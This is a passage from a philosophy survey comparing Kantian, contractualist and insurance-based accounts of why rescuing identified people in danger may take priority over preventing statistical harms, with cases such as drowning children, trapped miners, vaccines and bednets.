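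This deals with the fourth motorist, but the duty is hard to limit. Stohr describes a wealthy surgeon who volunteers for two weeks in a poor country. Patients will still need her after that, and going home is not one of her true needs, so Herman's duty seems to require the surgeon to stay indefinitely. The duty is also not obviously specific to rescue, since a child who will die of malaria without a net seems to have a true need for one. Herman has since revised her view, and her *Challenges of Beneficence* proposes three duties of assistance based on engaging with people's ends instead of meeting their needs.

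Stohr divides a single duty of beneficence into a wide duty to help sometimes and a narrow duty never to be indifferent to other people as beings with ends of their own. Usually we can avoid indifference without helping, for instance by wishing someone luck. Helping becomes obligatory when it is the only way to avoid indifference. A man standing by the lift buttons must hold the door for a group of elderly people, even though they could take the next lift, because any excuse he gave would be insincere. Stohr would presumably say something similar about the tourist's photograph. She adds that refusing a person who appeals to you directly can humiliate him in a way that neglecting distant strangers does not.

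But the man in Stohr's opening example is slumped unconscious over his steering wheel. He has asked for nothing, and he will never feel humiliated if another driver passes him by. In *Rescuing Ourselves from the Pond Analogy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum (2024) ask why spending money on a film doesn't show indifference to a person who will die, if donating the money would save that person. Stohr can reply that the donor gives at other times, but so does the passer-by, and this doesn't excuse him. They think she has assumed the difference between the pond and charity that she set out to explain, and they make the same complaint about Igneski. If each gift saved somebody, a donor who gave next month instead would also be leaving a particular person to die.

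Their own solution is to deny that each gift saves somebody. Doctors Without Borders plans its work around an expected budget, and its response to an earthquake would be much the same with or without one person's $100. Igneski could accept this, and it would help her. A donor would then have latitude because no definite person's life depends on the gift, an empirical fact that presupposes no moral difference.

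*The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* (Bauhn, 2011) reaches a similar position without Kant's theory. Following Alan Gewirth, Bauhn bases rescue on the victim's right to basic well-being, whereas Kant, as Sticker notes, thought that a victim has no right to a bystander's help. Parents, lifeguards and whoever pushed the child in must act before anyone else. If they cannot or will not, a bystander has a "duty of necessity", because the child will die without the bystander's help. The bystander need not accept the total and permanent loss of a capacity such as sight, but an opera singer must risk a cold. Bauhn also rejects the idea that each rescuer owes only a fair share, so he would say that Miller's Alice must go in.

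In Bauhn's counterpart to Miller's plane case, a man is hurrying to post money that will save ten people from starvation, but only if he posts it today. On the way he passes a drowning child. Bauhn says he must stop, because somebody else could still send the money and nobody else can save the child. If nobody else could save either the child or the ten, he should save the ten. This is in tension with Bauhn's view that idle bystanders' mere ability to help does not excuse anyone from helping. If other donors could send the money today but none will, the ten depend on this man just as the child does.

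### A distant button and a fixed deadline

Suppose a man has collapsed in a locked room in Chile and, because of a wiring fault, only a button on a desk in Leeds can open the door in time. The woman at the desk knows all this, and nobody else can reach the button. On Igneski's view she must press it, just as she would have to wade into a pond to save someone drowning. Herman, Stohr and Bauhn would agree, and few people will object, since the man's need is desperate, pressing the button requires no sacrifice from her, and he will die if she doesn't.

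The next case involves prevention. A retired engineer visiting a half-built chemical plant sees that a safety valve is faulty. Only she can fix it, which would take an afternoon, and the builders will seal it in concrete on Friday. If she does nothing, the valve will fail a year after the plant opens and kill a worker whom nobody has yet hired. She has no contract with the owners, so she has no special responsibility for the plant.

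Nobody is in danger yet, and there is no identified victim. Determinacy is better read as requiring a particular agent and a particular act than a particular victim. If it required a particular victim, the engineer's duty would be imperfect and she could go home, provided she did some good elsewhere, which is very hard to believe. An agent has no latitude when only one act will do, whether or not anybody can name the person it will save. Hill makes a similar point about self-improvement. Someone with a single chance to escape a life of mind-numbing labour may have to take it, because nothing else would count as seriously trying to develop her talents.

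If this is right, duties of rescue and duties of prevention can each either require a specific act or leave latitude. The engineer must act, even though the act is preventive. A donor asked to feed refugees who are already starving has latitude, because thousands of others could give and no particular gift is necessary. Donors usually have latitude about funding bednets and vaccines for the same reason, not because these are preventive.

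The engineer's case is clear partly because the harm is certain. If the valve had only a one in a thousand chance of killing anyone, the act would be just as definite, but fewer people would think she had to give up her afternoon. The determinacy of an act therefore doesn't settle how likely the harm must be for the act to be a strict duty.

### A victim among a hundred

Critics can object that whether a duty is determinate depends on chance. If one person is drowning and one swimmer is on the beach, the swimmer must save him. If ninety-nine others are drowning too, there is no particular person she must save. The first person's need hasn't changed, and she could still reach him, but he seems to be owed less because other people are also in danger.

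A Kantian can reply that the swimmer may now choose whom to save but must still save someone, and that even perfect duties ordinarily allow this latitude. Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe a case they credit to Igneski's *Perfect and Imperfect Duties to Aid* (2006), in which fifty people on a beach watch six children drowning and each could easily save at least one. If too few others go in, each bystander must save somebody, although no child can expect help from any particular bystander. The hundred victims likewise still have equal standing, and each has lost only the certainty of being chosen, which nobody could give to all of them.

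In *The Human Right to Subsistence and the Collective Duty to Aid* (2017), Igneski also extends determinacy to groups by matching a group of rescuers with the rescue they can carry out together. If four bystanders are present and the rescue needs only three, the fourth must still stand ready to help. She argues that, under present conditions, the affluent have a collective duty to the global poor that has the structure of a perfect duty. Each of the many victims therefore still has a claim to aid, rather than only a hope of charity, though each donor's share is unspecified until somebody divides up the work.

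These replies are convincing when the swimmer has time to save only one person, but less so when a rescuer could save many people one after another. Stohr thinks the surgeon in her example is permitted to fly home after two weeks, even though many patients still need her. But if a single patient is sitting in the waiting room as she leaves, she should operate if she possibly can, perhaps delaying her flight. Stohr's reasons are that a lone patient can more reasonably expect help than one among many, and that he has asked the surgeon directly.

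The surgeon's freedom to leave the larger group seems to come from the burden of operating for the rest of her life. That burden is a good reason to let her stop at some point, but it has nothing to do with how definite her next task is. If forty patients are in the waiting room on the last afternoon and she has time for one more operation, she has no more excuse to leave than if only one were waiting. If she may leave because forty operations would take too long, any one of the forty could fairly ask why his claim is weaker than the lone patient's, when each of them will die without the operation.

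## The contractualist view that the person at greatest risk has the strongest claim

Contractualists build their theory on what each person, such as any one of the surgeon's forty patients, can demand on his own behalf. In the best-known version, T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. Whether this favours rescue or prevention depends on how strong a claim is when the harm is only a risk. Several contractualists conclude that someone who will die without help has a stronger claim than anyone in a large group whose members each face a small danger.

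### Comparing claims one against one

Scanlon asks which principle would permit an act, and whether anyone could reasonably reject that principle. A person may object only for personal reasons, such as the pain or loss the principle would bring him, and may not appeal to the combined losses of several people. To choose between two options, a contractualist compares the strongest individual objection to each and takes the option whose strongest objection is weaker.

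Scanlon's Transmitter Room case illustrates the procedure. Jones is trapped in a television station with electrical equipment on his arm. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, but his injury will not get worse if he waits. To free him, the station must stop broadcasting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match will not end for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006), posted during that year's tournament, presents the case and jokes that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

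Utilitarians, who add up benefits and harms across people, must accept that enough disappointed viewers would outweigh Jones. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the resistance to this by quoting C. S. Lewis on toothache. If two people in a room each have a toothache, someone may say the room contains twice the pain, but nobody in it feels twice the pain. Scanlon does let numbers break ties. If we can save either one person or two others from death, the strongest claims on each side are equal, so we should save the two.

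Scanlon uses the same test to support his Rescue Principle. Under this principle, if we can prevent something very bad from happening, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. The person in trouble could reasonably reject any weaker principle, since he has far more to lose than the helper. Scanlon also counts what the helper has already sacrificed in earlier rescues, so the demand has a limit. The principle covers prevention as well as relief, as David Miller complained. If contractualists treat the two differently, the difference must come from how they measure claims under risk.

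### Before and after the outcome is known

In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends an ex ante version of the theory, which measures each person's claim by his prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger sets out one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
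- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- The third saves 999,000 children unharmed but is useless for the other thousand, whom the doctors can already identify.

An ex post contractualist looks at the harms people end up suffering. With the second vaccine, about a thousand children will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. A child who dies has a stronger objection than a child left with a paralysed leg, so the ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine.

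The ex ante view multiplies each child's possible loss by its probability. Suppose a life in full health scores 10, a life with one paralysed leg scores 8 and death scores 0. The second vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, to each child, and the first is worth 8. Every parent choosing for their own child would therefore take the second. Frick can tell each family afterwards that he did what was best for their child on the evidence he had. He cannot say this to the families of the thousand identified children if he uses the third vaccine. On the ex ante view, then, the second vaccine is better than the first and the first is better than the third, while on the ex post view the second and third are likely to rank equally.

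Frick's argument is persuasive here because the children's interests do not conflict. It would be strange to paralyse a million legs so that we can justify ourselves to each child, when each child's parents would beg us not to. But when we must choose between treating a sick person and protecting a healthy group, their interests conflict from the beginning, so Frick needs a further argument for those cases.

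### Alice and the five tablets

Norman Daniels at first thought that the preference for identified victims could not have any moral force, but by *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) he thought that reasonable people could disagree about it. Kelleher's *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (2013) discusses the case Daniels uses. There are five tablets for six people. Alice will die unless she gets all five. Each of the other five people has a 1-in-5 chance of dying of the same disease, and one tablet would remove that risk.

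Giving Alice the tablets saves one life. Giving one to each of the five others also saves one life in expectation (5 × 1/5). Daniels still believes we have a stronger obligation to treat Alice because she is worse off than any of the others, with a 100% risk of death compared with their 20%. For anyone who doesn't share this reaction, he offers a case in which Alice needs a thousand tablets that could instead remove a 0.1% risk of death from each of a thousand people. The expected benefit is still one life on each side, but each competing claim is now tiny.

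Kelleher (2012), in *Prevention vs. Treatment*, reviewed a collection in which Daniels gives the same case with a patient called Cory. Kelleher reports that Daniels was unsure whether concentrated risk could do more than break ties. If vaccinating the group would save two lives, Daniels might well vaccinate the group.

In Frick's version of the trapped-miner case, Jones is now the trapped miner, and the money for rescuing him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred other miners, saving two lives in expectation. Frick first considers a choice between saving Ann from certain death and cutting Bob's risk from 3% to 1%, and says we should plainly save Ann. Each of the hundred miners has the same claim as Bob, and contractualists don't add claims together, so the hundred have no stronger claim than Bob alone. Frick concludes that we should rescue Jones.

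The argument applies to health care as well as to mines. A patient who will die without treatment nearly always has more at stake than any one person whom a screening programme or a vaccine would protect, so on this view treatment takes priority over prevention even when prevention would save more lives. Frick has applied the same reasoning to spending on HIV.

If there were a thousand other miners, rescuing Jones would mean losing twenty lives in expectation, and Frick accepts that his theory then "goes too far". He says that other moral principles, such as concern about the total loss of life, must override it at some point. Rüger replies that if a contractualist turns to utilitarian reasons whenever his theory gives the wrong answer, the theory explains very little. That is a little harsh, since most people think several kinds of reason bear on what we should do. But Frick doesn't say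 at what point the other principles override his theory, and health budgets often involve choosing between saving one life and saving somewhere between two and twenty.

Daniels measures the strength of a person's claim by how much danger the person is in, while Frick measures it by how much a policy would improve the person's prospects. Suppose a drug would lower a dying patient's risk of death from 100% to 98%. The patient's gain is the same size as Bob's, so the patient has a stronger claim than Bob on Daniels's measure but not on Frick's.

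Stefánsson offers a reason to side with Daniels. Just as a first pair of shoes is worth more to someone than an eleventh, an extra chance of survival may matter more morally when the person who gets it has little chance already. This would justify giving a dying patient's claim extra weight without banning adding claims together, so enough lives on the other side could still outweigh his. However, Stefánsson allows that extra chances may become more valuable again when a person is already very close to certain survival, as most people protected by a seat-belt law are.

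### Small risks that add up to many deaths

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a population's risks often form a bell curve, with a few people in great danger and many more in a little danger. More deaths can occur in the large middle group than in the small group at high risk. Lowering everyone's risk slightly, for instance by cleaning up the air, may therefore prevent more deaths than treating the people in most danger, although hardly anyone would notice the benefit.

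Kelleher illustrates this with a country of 300 million people, each with a 2-in-10-million chance of getting and dying of a disease. Halving the risk prevents 30 deaths but lowers each person's chance of death by only 1 in 10 million, the same risk an average American takes on an average car trip. If someone can reasonably take that risk to buy a cupcake, he can surely take it to save a dying stranger. A contractualist can therefore defend spending the money on the dying patient as a sacrifice that every citizen could reasonably accept.

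Tony Hope, a medical ethicist, considers this view the most powerful argument for paying more to save identified patients, but thinks it fails. He imagines a trapped miner whom rescue parties of different sizes could save. The larger the party, the safer each rescuer is. The expected number of deaths among the rescuers is their number multiplied by the risk to each.

| Rescuers | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths among rescuers |
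|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

A volunteer who is going anyway has reason to prefer the largest party, because he is ten times safer in it than in the smallest. Yet the largest party loses about ten people to save one. Hope thinks an officer who organised it would be acting very questionably, even though every rescuer could reasonably accept the risk. He argues that when a health service spends more per year of life gained on kidney dialysis than on cholesterol-lowering statins, it in effect volunteers everyone who could have had statins for such a rescue party.

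A defender of the ex ante view can avoid part of this problem. If 100,000 people volunteer and the officer chooses a hundred by lot, each volunteer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going and then a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The overall risk is 1 in a million, a hundred times lower than if everyone were sent. The small party is therefore in every volunteer's interest before the draw, but afterwards the hundred who must go would each be safer if everyone came along. So which party the theory recommends depends on when we measure people's prospects. The reply also doesn't help with dialysis, where sending a smaller party isn't an option.

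Kelleher accepts Hope's conclusion but raises three objections to the argument. One is that the rescuers take on a new danger, while people who go without statins only remain in a danger they already faced. In common-sense morality, harming people is often worse than failing to help them, and readers may object to the rescue party because it seems to send people to their deaths. Kelleher is not sure how much this objection weakens Hope's argument. The objection removes one reason for thinking that the health service acts wrongly, but it gives no reason to prefer dialysis, since the service fails to help somebody whichever treatment it funds.

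Hope also assumes that the badness of death is the only reason to save the miner. In the film *Saving Private Ryan*, a general risks several soldiers to bring one home because the man's mother has already lost three sons. If her claim to the mission is stronger than anyone's claim against it, the mission might be right even though it doesn't minimise deaths. Kelleher points out that claims could justify a rescue that results in deaths, though he isn't defending the general's order. Hope therefore needs to show that dying patients have no such claim.

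Finally, the ten rescuers in Hope's story must die, but many people who could benefit from statins could protect themselves equally well through diet and exercise. The dialysis patient has no such alternative. Kelleher tests whether this difference matters by imagining a vaccine that protects unbelted drivers in crashes. If everyone already wears a seat belt and finds it only mildly annoying, few of us would fund the vaccine ahead of a cure for a fatal disease.

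In the end, Kelleher doesn't think that self-help justifies putting treatment first. Many patients now in danger could have reduced their own risk years ago, so the same argument would count against them. People also have little reason to change their habits for a benefit as small as 1 in 10 million, so most won't without outside encouragement, and a health service has to decide whether to pay for that. One could add that people can't reduce some risks on their own, such as those from a city's polluted air.

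### Whether the strongest claim should win

Kelleher next asks whether Alice's stronger claim should decide the matter. Daniels seems to hold that it should when one life is at stake on each side, but not when vaccination would save more lives. Suppose we can either cure Alice or remove a 5-in-a-million risk from each of a million people. Alice's claim is far stronger than any other, yet Daniels would probably vaccinate, since five lives are at stake. He doesn't explain why the strength of her claim decides the first case but not the second.

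Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler avoid the problem by denying that Alice's claim is stronger. If one of the million will die without the vaccine, that person will one day be just as badly off as Alice is now. Alice therefore faces one equal claim in the original case and five in the larger one, so we can decide by counting claims. Kelleher objects that claims cannot depend on what happens later. Suppose Alice has a 99% chance of dying, we cure someone else's headache instead, and she happens to survive. Brock and Wikler would have to say that she never had a claim to our help, which is very hard to believe.

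Kelleher himself thinks that Alice has by far the strongest claim, but that we needn't always satisfy the strongest claim. In one example, an enemy has left behind two automated firing squads, and we can stop only one. One will shoot a single prisoner, and the other will shoot someone chosen at random from a thousand prisoners. The lone prisoner faces certain death and each of the others a 0.1% risk, as in Daniels's thousand-pill version. Kelleher sees no reason to stop one firing squad rather than the other. If he is right, concentrated risk can't even break ties, let alone outweigh additional lives.

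Kelleher admits he isn't sure how far to trust this reaction, and the case is weak support for a theory. But the firing squads make both dangers equally immediate, whereas in Daniels's case readers may favour Alice partly because she is ill now and the others are not.

Kelleher still wants to say that no number of headaches outweighs a death, so he needs to explain why we may add up small risks of death but not headaches. Rüger suggests a reason. However many headaches we add together, nobody suffers anything worse than a headache, but a thousand small risks of death together make it likely that somebody will die. An objection to adding up harms when no single person suffers the total doesn't obviously apply to risks that will probably kill someone.

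Kelleher notes that he, Daniels, and Brock and Wikler all support prevention when it saves more lives, and he finds this agreement somewhat reassuring. But he was writing two years before Frick's article, and Frick would rescue Jones instead of saving two other miners.

### Victims nobody can name

Scanlon originally defended an ex post view but has since changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article. Critics of the ex ante view think it gives too much weight to what we happen not to know. In a case from Rüger, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. We must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other twenty-five, whose cracking glass will leave each hostage inside slightly but permanently disfigured. If we don't choose, he will kill everyone.

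If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we must spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Letting the villain shoot at that box has an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, for each hostage, while letting him shoot at the others has an expected value of about 9.52. On the ex ante view, we should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger finds it incredible that making the glass opaque could matter so much. By the same reasoning, a vaccine that is forbidden when test results identify its victims would become permissible if officials lost those results.

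Frick could answer that every hostage, if asked in advance, would want us to choose the ordinary box. This is a serious reply, but it is less reassuring when the victim is already there and we just don't know who it is.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) takes a middle position. He thinks it matters whether someone's fate is already settled, regardless of whether anyone can name that person. He considers four ways of averting a disaster, each of which puts forty million Californians at risk. In each case, the alternative is a measure that will cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose his leg.

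| Case | How the harm occurs | Risk to each Californian, as far as anyone knows | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Kills the one person with a certain gene | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | Kills one person at random | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate random risk for each person | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | Kills everyone or nobody | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

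In the dust case, one particular Californian faces certain death, and Steuwer thinks that person's claim is as strong as it would be if we knew their name. It therefore outweighs Bob Johnson's claim to keep his leg. In the wheel case, nobody's fate is settled when we act, so each Californian has only a tiny claim, and Steuwer would save Bob's leg instead.

On this view, some prevention would have the same priority as rescue. If a screening programme finds people who already have a tumour that will kill them unless doctors catch it, each of those people has a claim as strong as Alice's, even though nobody yet knows who they are. People would have a much weaker claim to a vaccine against a disease that strikes at random.

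The gas is a correlated risk, which is also a problem for the ex post view. In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (2020), Rüger proposes that an ex post contractualist should compare the expected strength of the strongest complaint against each option. The gas has only a 1-in-40-million chance of killing anyone, so the expected strength of the strongest complaint is close to zero, however many people would die together. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists who discount for probability cannot treat equal statistical losses equally. They accuse the ex ante view of bias against statistical lives, but their own view has a similar bias when the danger strikes everyone at once. Emma Curran and Bob Fischer have used contractualist arguments to question the priority of preventing extinction, including extinction caused by AI.

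Another well-known difficulty for the ex post view is that many socially valuable, ordinary activities will eventually kill someone, and the victim's objection is stronger than anyone else's interest in the activity. An ex post contractualist has to explain why we may continue these activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* acknowledges this difficulty but defends the view as a live option.

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that ex post contractualists should give up equal treatment for a different reason. Suppose you must either fire a revolver once at a person in front of you, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy an opaque box that has a 1-in-6 chance of containing someone. The expected loss is a sixth of a life either way, but Zameska says you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification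 to actual people and only the person in front of you is certain to exist. If someone is in the box, the two claims are equal and you could justify either choice. If the box is empty, nobody has a claim that could justify firing at the person in front of you.

Zameska takes this to support a limited priority for identified victims, because if we can identify someone, we know they exist. The argument doesn't cover the hundred miners in Frick's case or the five people competing with Alice. They certainly exist, and only the outcome is uncertain, as it is for the person facing the revolver. The argument works better for people who may never be born. Even then, Zameska recognises that it doesn't apply when the statistical deaths are certain to occur, and a programme as large as the malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo comes very close to that certainty.

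Zameska's principle is harder to accept when the box might contain many people. If there is a 1-in-6 chance that it contains a hundred, the principle still seems to require destroying it to spare one person a 1-in-6 risk, even though the expected number of deaths is nearly seventeen. Zameska attributes this to contractualists' general refusal to add up claims, but if we knew the hundred were inside, Scanlon's tie-breaking rule would favour sparing them. Their number makes no difference in the uncertain case because Zameska gives priority to people who certainly exist.

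### When concentrated risk and rescue come apart

Frick's argument gives the best contractualist case for rescuing a drowning child before building a fence around the pond. The drowning child has far more at stake than any one of the children the fence would protect. But the argument applies wherever one person's risk is much greater than everyone else's, whether the danger is present or future.

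Suppose a ferry with a hundred passengers is caught in a storm, and each passenger has a 2% chance of drowning tonight unless a lifeboat goes out. A hospital needs the same crew and fuel to fetch medicine for a woman who will recover from a disease if she starts treatment this week, but will otherwise certainly die of it in ten years. Most people would call the ferry the emergency and the medicine a precaution. But Frick's comparison of claims favours the woman, even though sending the lifeboat would save two lives in expectation, because no passenger stands to lose more than a 2% chance of survival. If that seems wrong, something besides concentrated risk must be affecting our judgement, such as the number of lives or the immediacy of the danger.

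The comparison also applies only when claims compete. It may require a hospital to treat Alice before vaccinating the others, but it doesn't entitle the hospital to leave them unvaccinated once it has enough tablets for everyone. Someone who spends money on a holiday instead of malaria nets isn't choosing a stronger claim over a weaker one. Although the children's claims may be small, he needs to show that his claim to the holiday is stronger.

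## The insurance view of emergency duties

Frick compares the claims of people competing for help on a particular occasion. In *The ethics of emergencies*, Sterri and Moen (2020) instead explain the duty of rescue by asking, before anyone is in trouble, which general rule about helping would leave everyone better off. On their Informal-Insurance Model, someone who wades into the pond to help contributes to an insurance scheme that also protects him.

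They start by making the rescue more expensive. The passer-by will ruin clothes, a phone and a laptop worth about $3,000, the amount they think the Against Malaria Foundation needs to save one more life. The cost and expected benefit now match those of a donation, but most people still think only the rescue is obligatory.

### Singer's single principle and Temkin's exception

Singer and Unger think both are obligatory, because one principle covers emergencies and everything else. Sterri and Moen value this simplicity but think it has consequences that few people can accept. Suppose a driver finds a man with a broken leg after a car accident and offers to take him to hospital. The man, a chief executive, argues convincingly that getting to a business meeting matters more than getting to hospital quickly. If we must always do what is best, the driver has to take him to the meeting.

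Sterri and Moen take another case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. You are on your way to sell an uninsured Rolex and donate the proceeds, which will save three children from malaria, when you see a child drowning. You have no time to take the watch off, and the water will ruin it. Nobody is watching, so walking on won't weaken a useful norm. As Sterri and Moen present him, Temkin thinks consequentialism goes wrong here because it doesn't give emergencies priority when ignoring them would do more good. They group him with Kamm and Waldron, who also treat emergencies as special. These views fit common sense, but Sterri and Moen think that their defenders have struggled to explain what makes emergencies special, and that a duty limited to emergencies looks ad hoc.

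Temkin's own account is broader. In *Being Good in a World of Need*, he argues that a decent person cares about virtue, fairness and justice as well as doing the most good. He notes that we admire rescuers who search the rubble days after an earthquake on the off chance of finding a survivor, although the number of lives saved would almost never justify the cost. He even thinks we should sometimes help people in dire straits when this may ultimately do more harm than good. He is mostly discussing distant people in poor countries, so this is not a special rule for emergencies we happen to walk past. Temkin could therefore answer the charge of being ad hoc by saying that urgent need is one of several things that always matter. But he would still have to say how heavily urgency weighs against three other lives.

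### When a norm of mutual help pays

People meet some needs by themselves, such as getting dressed, and meet others through trade. Insurance suits large losses that happen to an unlucky few. In Sterri and Moen's example, a car costs $10,000 and thieves steal one in a hundred each year, so a hundred owners can each pay $100 and replace the stolen one. Insuring against a dirty car would be pointless because every car gets dirty, so members would only pay for their own washes through a pool. They would also take less care to keep their cars clean, which insurers call moral hazard.

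Sterri and Moen think a norm of mutual help can take the place of a contract when the danger is serious, rare and unexpected, and people nearby must act at once. Someone choking in a restaurant, for example, has no time to negotiate. A genuine emergency should also be easy to recognise and hard to fake. A much wider norm would be a nuisance. If strangers had to babysit whenever you had a headache, you would have to do the same for them, and people would put up with less discomfort before asking for help. Moral hazard can affect rescue too, and Rulli and Wendler argue in *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions* that people sometimes have a duty to avoid needing rescue.

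Dying of malaria is as bad as drowning, but a child's need for a bednet doesn't meet these conditions. We know about the need in advance, and anyone with enough money can meet it from anywhere. A child pulled from a pond usually goes back to normal life, whereas a family that receives a net is still poor. If we had to rush to help whenever we learned of someone in poverty, we would live in a constant emergency and find it hard to function as friends, parents or workers. Sterri and Moen would usually leave constant and predictable needs to institutions, but they allow that beneficence may still require people to give away a substantial part of their income.

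Like someone who doesn't donate, a bystander who ignores a drowning child fails in beneficence. Sterri and Moen think he also free-rides, because he enjoys the protection of the norm but refuses to do what it requires of him. This is how they explain why people condemn him more harshly than the non-donor.

The model also supports the usual verdicts in the two problem cases. The owner of the Rolex must stop, because many people could donate but few can save this child, and because the norm would collapse if people could excuse themselves by saying they were on their way to give to charity. The driver must take the executive to hospital but not to his meeting, because a norm requiring more than getting people out of danger would be too burdensome. Sterri and Moen can support these verdicts without making emergencies a basic exception in morality. They need only a general principle, such as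 following the rules that everyone could rationally accept, and facts about when insurance works.

Sterri and Moen's answer to the Rolex case is less secure than it looks, because how strongly their model supports saving the drowning child depends on which moral theory one combines it with. Nobody is watching, so a single breach would not make the norm collapse. A rule-consequentialist, who asks which rules would have the best results if everyone followed them, can say that the rule still applies. That reply is not open to an act-consequentialist, who judges each act by its own results. Sterri and Moen advise act-consequentialists to follow the norm almost always, since people misjudge consequences in their own favour, and to blame those who break it even when breaking it was right. But they accept that letting one child drown would arguably be right if it would save a thousand distant people.

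### What a member pays and receives

Invented figures can illustrate why joining would be worth the cost. Suppose each member has a 1-in-1,000 lifetime chance of being in deadly danger that one bystander could end at a cost of $3,000. Every rescue has one victim and one rescuer, so if the burden falls at random, each member can expect to carry out an average of 0.001 rescues, at an expected cost of $3 (1/1,000 × $3,000). In return, the member's risk of death falls by 1 in 1,000. If one rescuer in a hundred dies in the attempt, that adds only 1 in 100,000 back to the member's risk.

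Unlike a car insurance premium, the $3 is only an average. Most members pay nothing, and about one in a thousand pays $3,000. Sterri and Moen think this explains why rescue can be so demanding. In their version of Unger's sports-car case, the car is uninsured and holds the owner's life savings. They lean towards saying he must still sacrifice it for the child, because people should not be calculating prices in a life-or-death situation, though they concede that this may be too much to ask. They add that the community should reimburse rescuers where it can, an idea they credit to Haydar and Øverland's *Hypocrisy, Poverty Alleviation, and Two Types of Emergencies* (2019). Haydar and Øverland are more sceptical, and think that understanding how people come to hold such demanding intuitions about rescue should make us less confident in some of the intuitions Singer relies on.

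The bargain also depends on members having roughly equal chances of giving and needing help. A strong swimmer who lives beside a dangerous beach might carry out twenty rescues in her life, at a cost of $60,000, for the same 1-in-1,000 protection. Reimbursement would solve most of that problem. But it would not give a rich donor a self-interested reason to join a scheme for supplying bednets, because he knows he will never lack one. This may be a bigger obstacle to including poverty in mutual insurance than the predictability of the need.

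Some evidence for the model comes from a simulation of cattle herders. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) simulated a Maasai arrangement called *osotua*, in which partners ask for animals only when in need and give whenever they can without endangering their own herds. Herds survived longer in pairs that followed this rule than in pairs that kept track of debts. But both rules consistently did better than no exchange only when partners gave at least 80% of the time. That fits Sterri and Moen's claim that emergency norms need strict compliance, although a simulation of two herders is limited evidence about millions of strangers.

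### People who can never repay

If rescue is a premium, it is unclear why the scheme should cover people who contribute nothing to it. An infant cannot rescue anyone, and some adults never will be able to. Outsiders, such as Miller's traveller in a foreign country, are as much of a problem here as they were for the social-contract theories.

Sterri and Moen want emergency norms to be simple, and a rescuer who stopped to check whether the victim belonged to the scheme might arrive too late. The scheme can also cover infants and visitors, since every adult was once an infant and many people travel. To cover someone who will never be able to help anybody, they can appeal to a version of contractualism in which people choose rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Everyone would want such a person covered, since anyone might turn out to be that person.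 Rule-consequentialists can reach the same result more directly, because saving a life does good whether or not the person can return the favour.

However, someone behind the veil might also turn out to be a child in a malarial district, and would want protection against malaria too. Sterri and Moen could reply that people behind the veil would choose to deal with malaria through taxes and health services instead of relying on bystanders. This is plausible, but it only shows that people should carry out the two duties in different ways, not that the duty to prevent malaria is less strict.

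### Whether mutual advantage is the right reason

A man who saves a child to keep up his own insurance seems to act for the wrong reason. If he walks on, he chiefly wrongs the child, not the other members of the scheme. Sterri and Moen can reply that the model explains why the norm is worth having, and that a rescuer need not think about insurance. Aktipis and colleagues report that *osotua* partners consider it inappropriate to speak of debt or payment, although the arrangement protects them both. People can benefit from a norm while acting out of concern for whoever is in trouble.

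This addresses the rescuer's motive but doesn't explain why walking on is so wrong. Suppose a traveller comes across a drowning child in a country where nobody ever helps strangers, and no one will find out what he does. He has no local scheme to free-ride on, yet few people would think his duty weaker than it would be at home. Sterri and Moen can say that beneficence still gives him a reason to act, but they also hold that the duty in the pond case is not even predominantly one of beneficence. Without the scheme, his duty should therefore shrink to something like the duty to donate. They could instead say that he must follow the rules that would be best if everyone accepted them, whether or not the people around him do. That would restore the strict duty, but free-riding would no longer explain it.

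### When everyone is in danger at once

Sterri and Moen developed the model for emergencies in which some people are in danger and others are not. One can infer that it fails when everyone is in danger at once, because nobody can then carry out a rescue. If each member's risk of death were still 1 in 1,000 but came entirely from a single flood that would drown the whole membership, each person would be just as willing to help as before, but nobody would be able to rescue the others when the flood came.

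Aktipis and colleagues similarly think that when herders' needs all arise at the same time, neither kind of exchange is likely to benefit people beyond close kin. Hao, Armbruster and Hütt (2015), in *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, simulated a hundred herders over fifty years and varied the clustering of about 500 disasters. Support networks raised survival rates by more than 50%. Survival fell when disasters clustered in time but rose when they clustered in place, partly because later disasters often struck places where the herds had already died.

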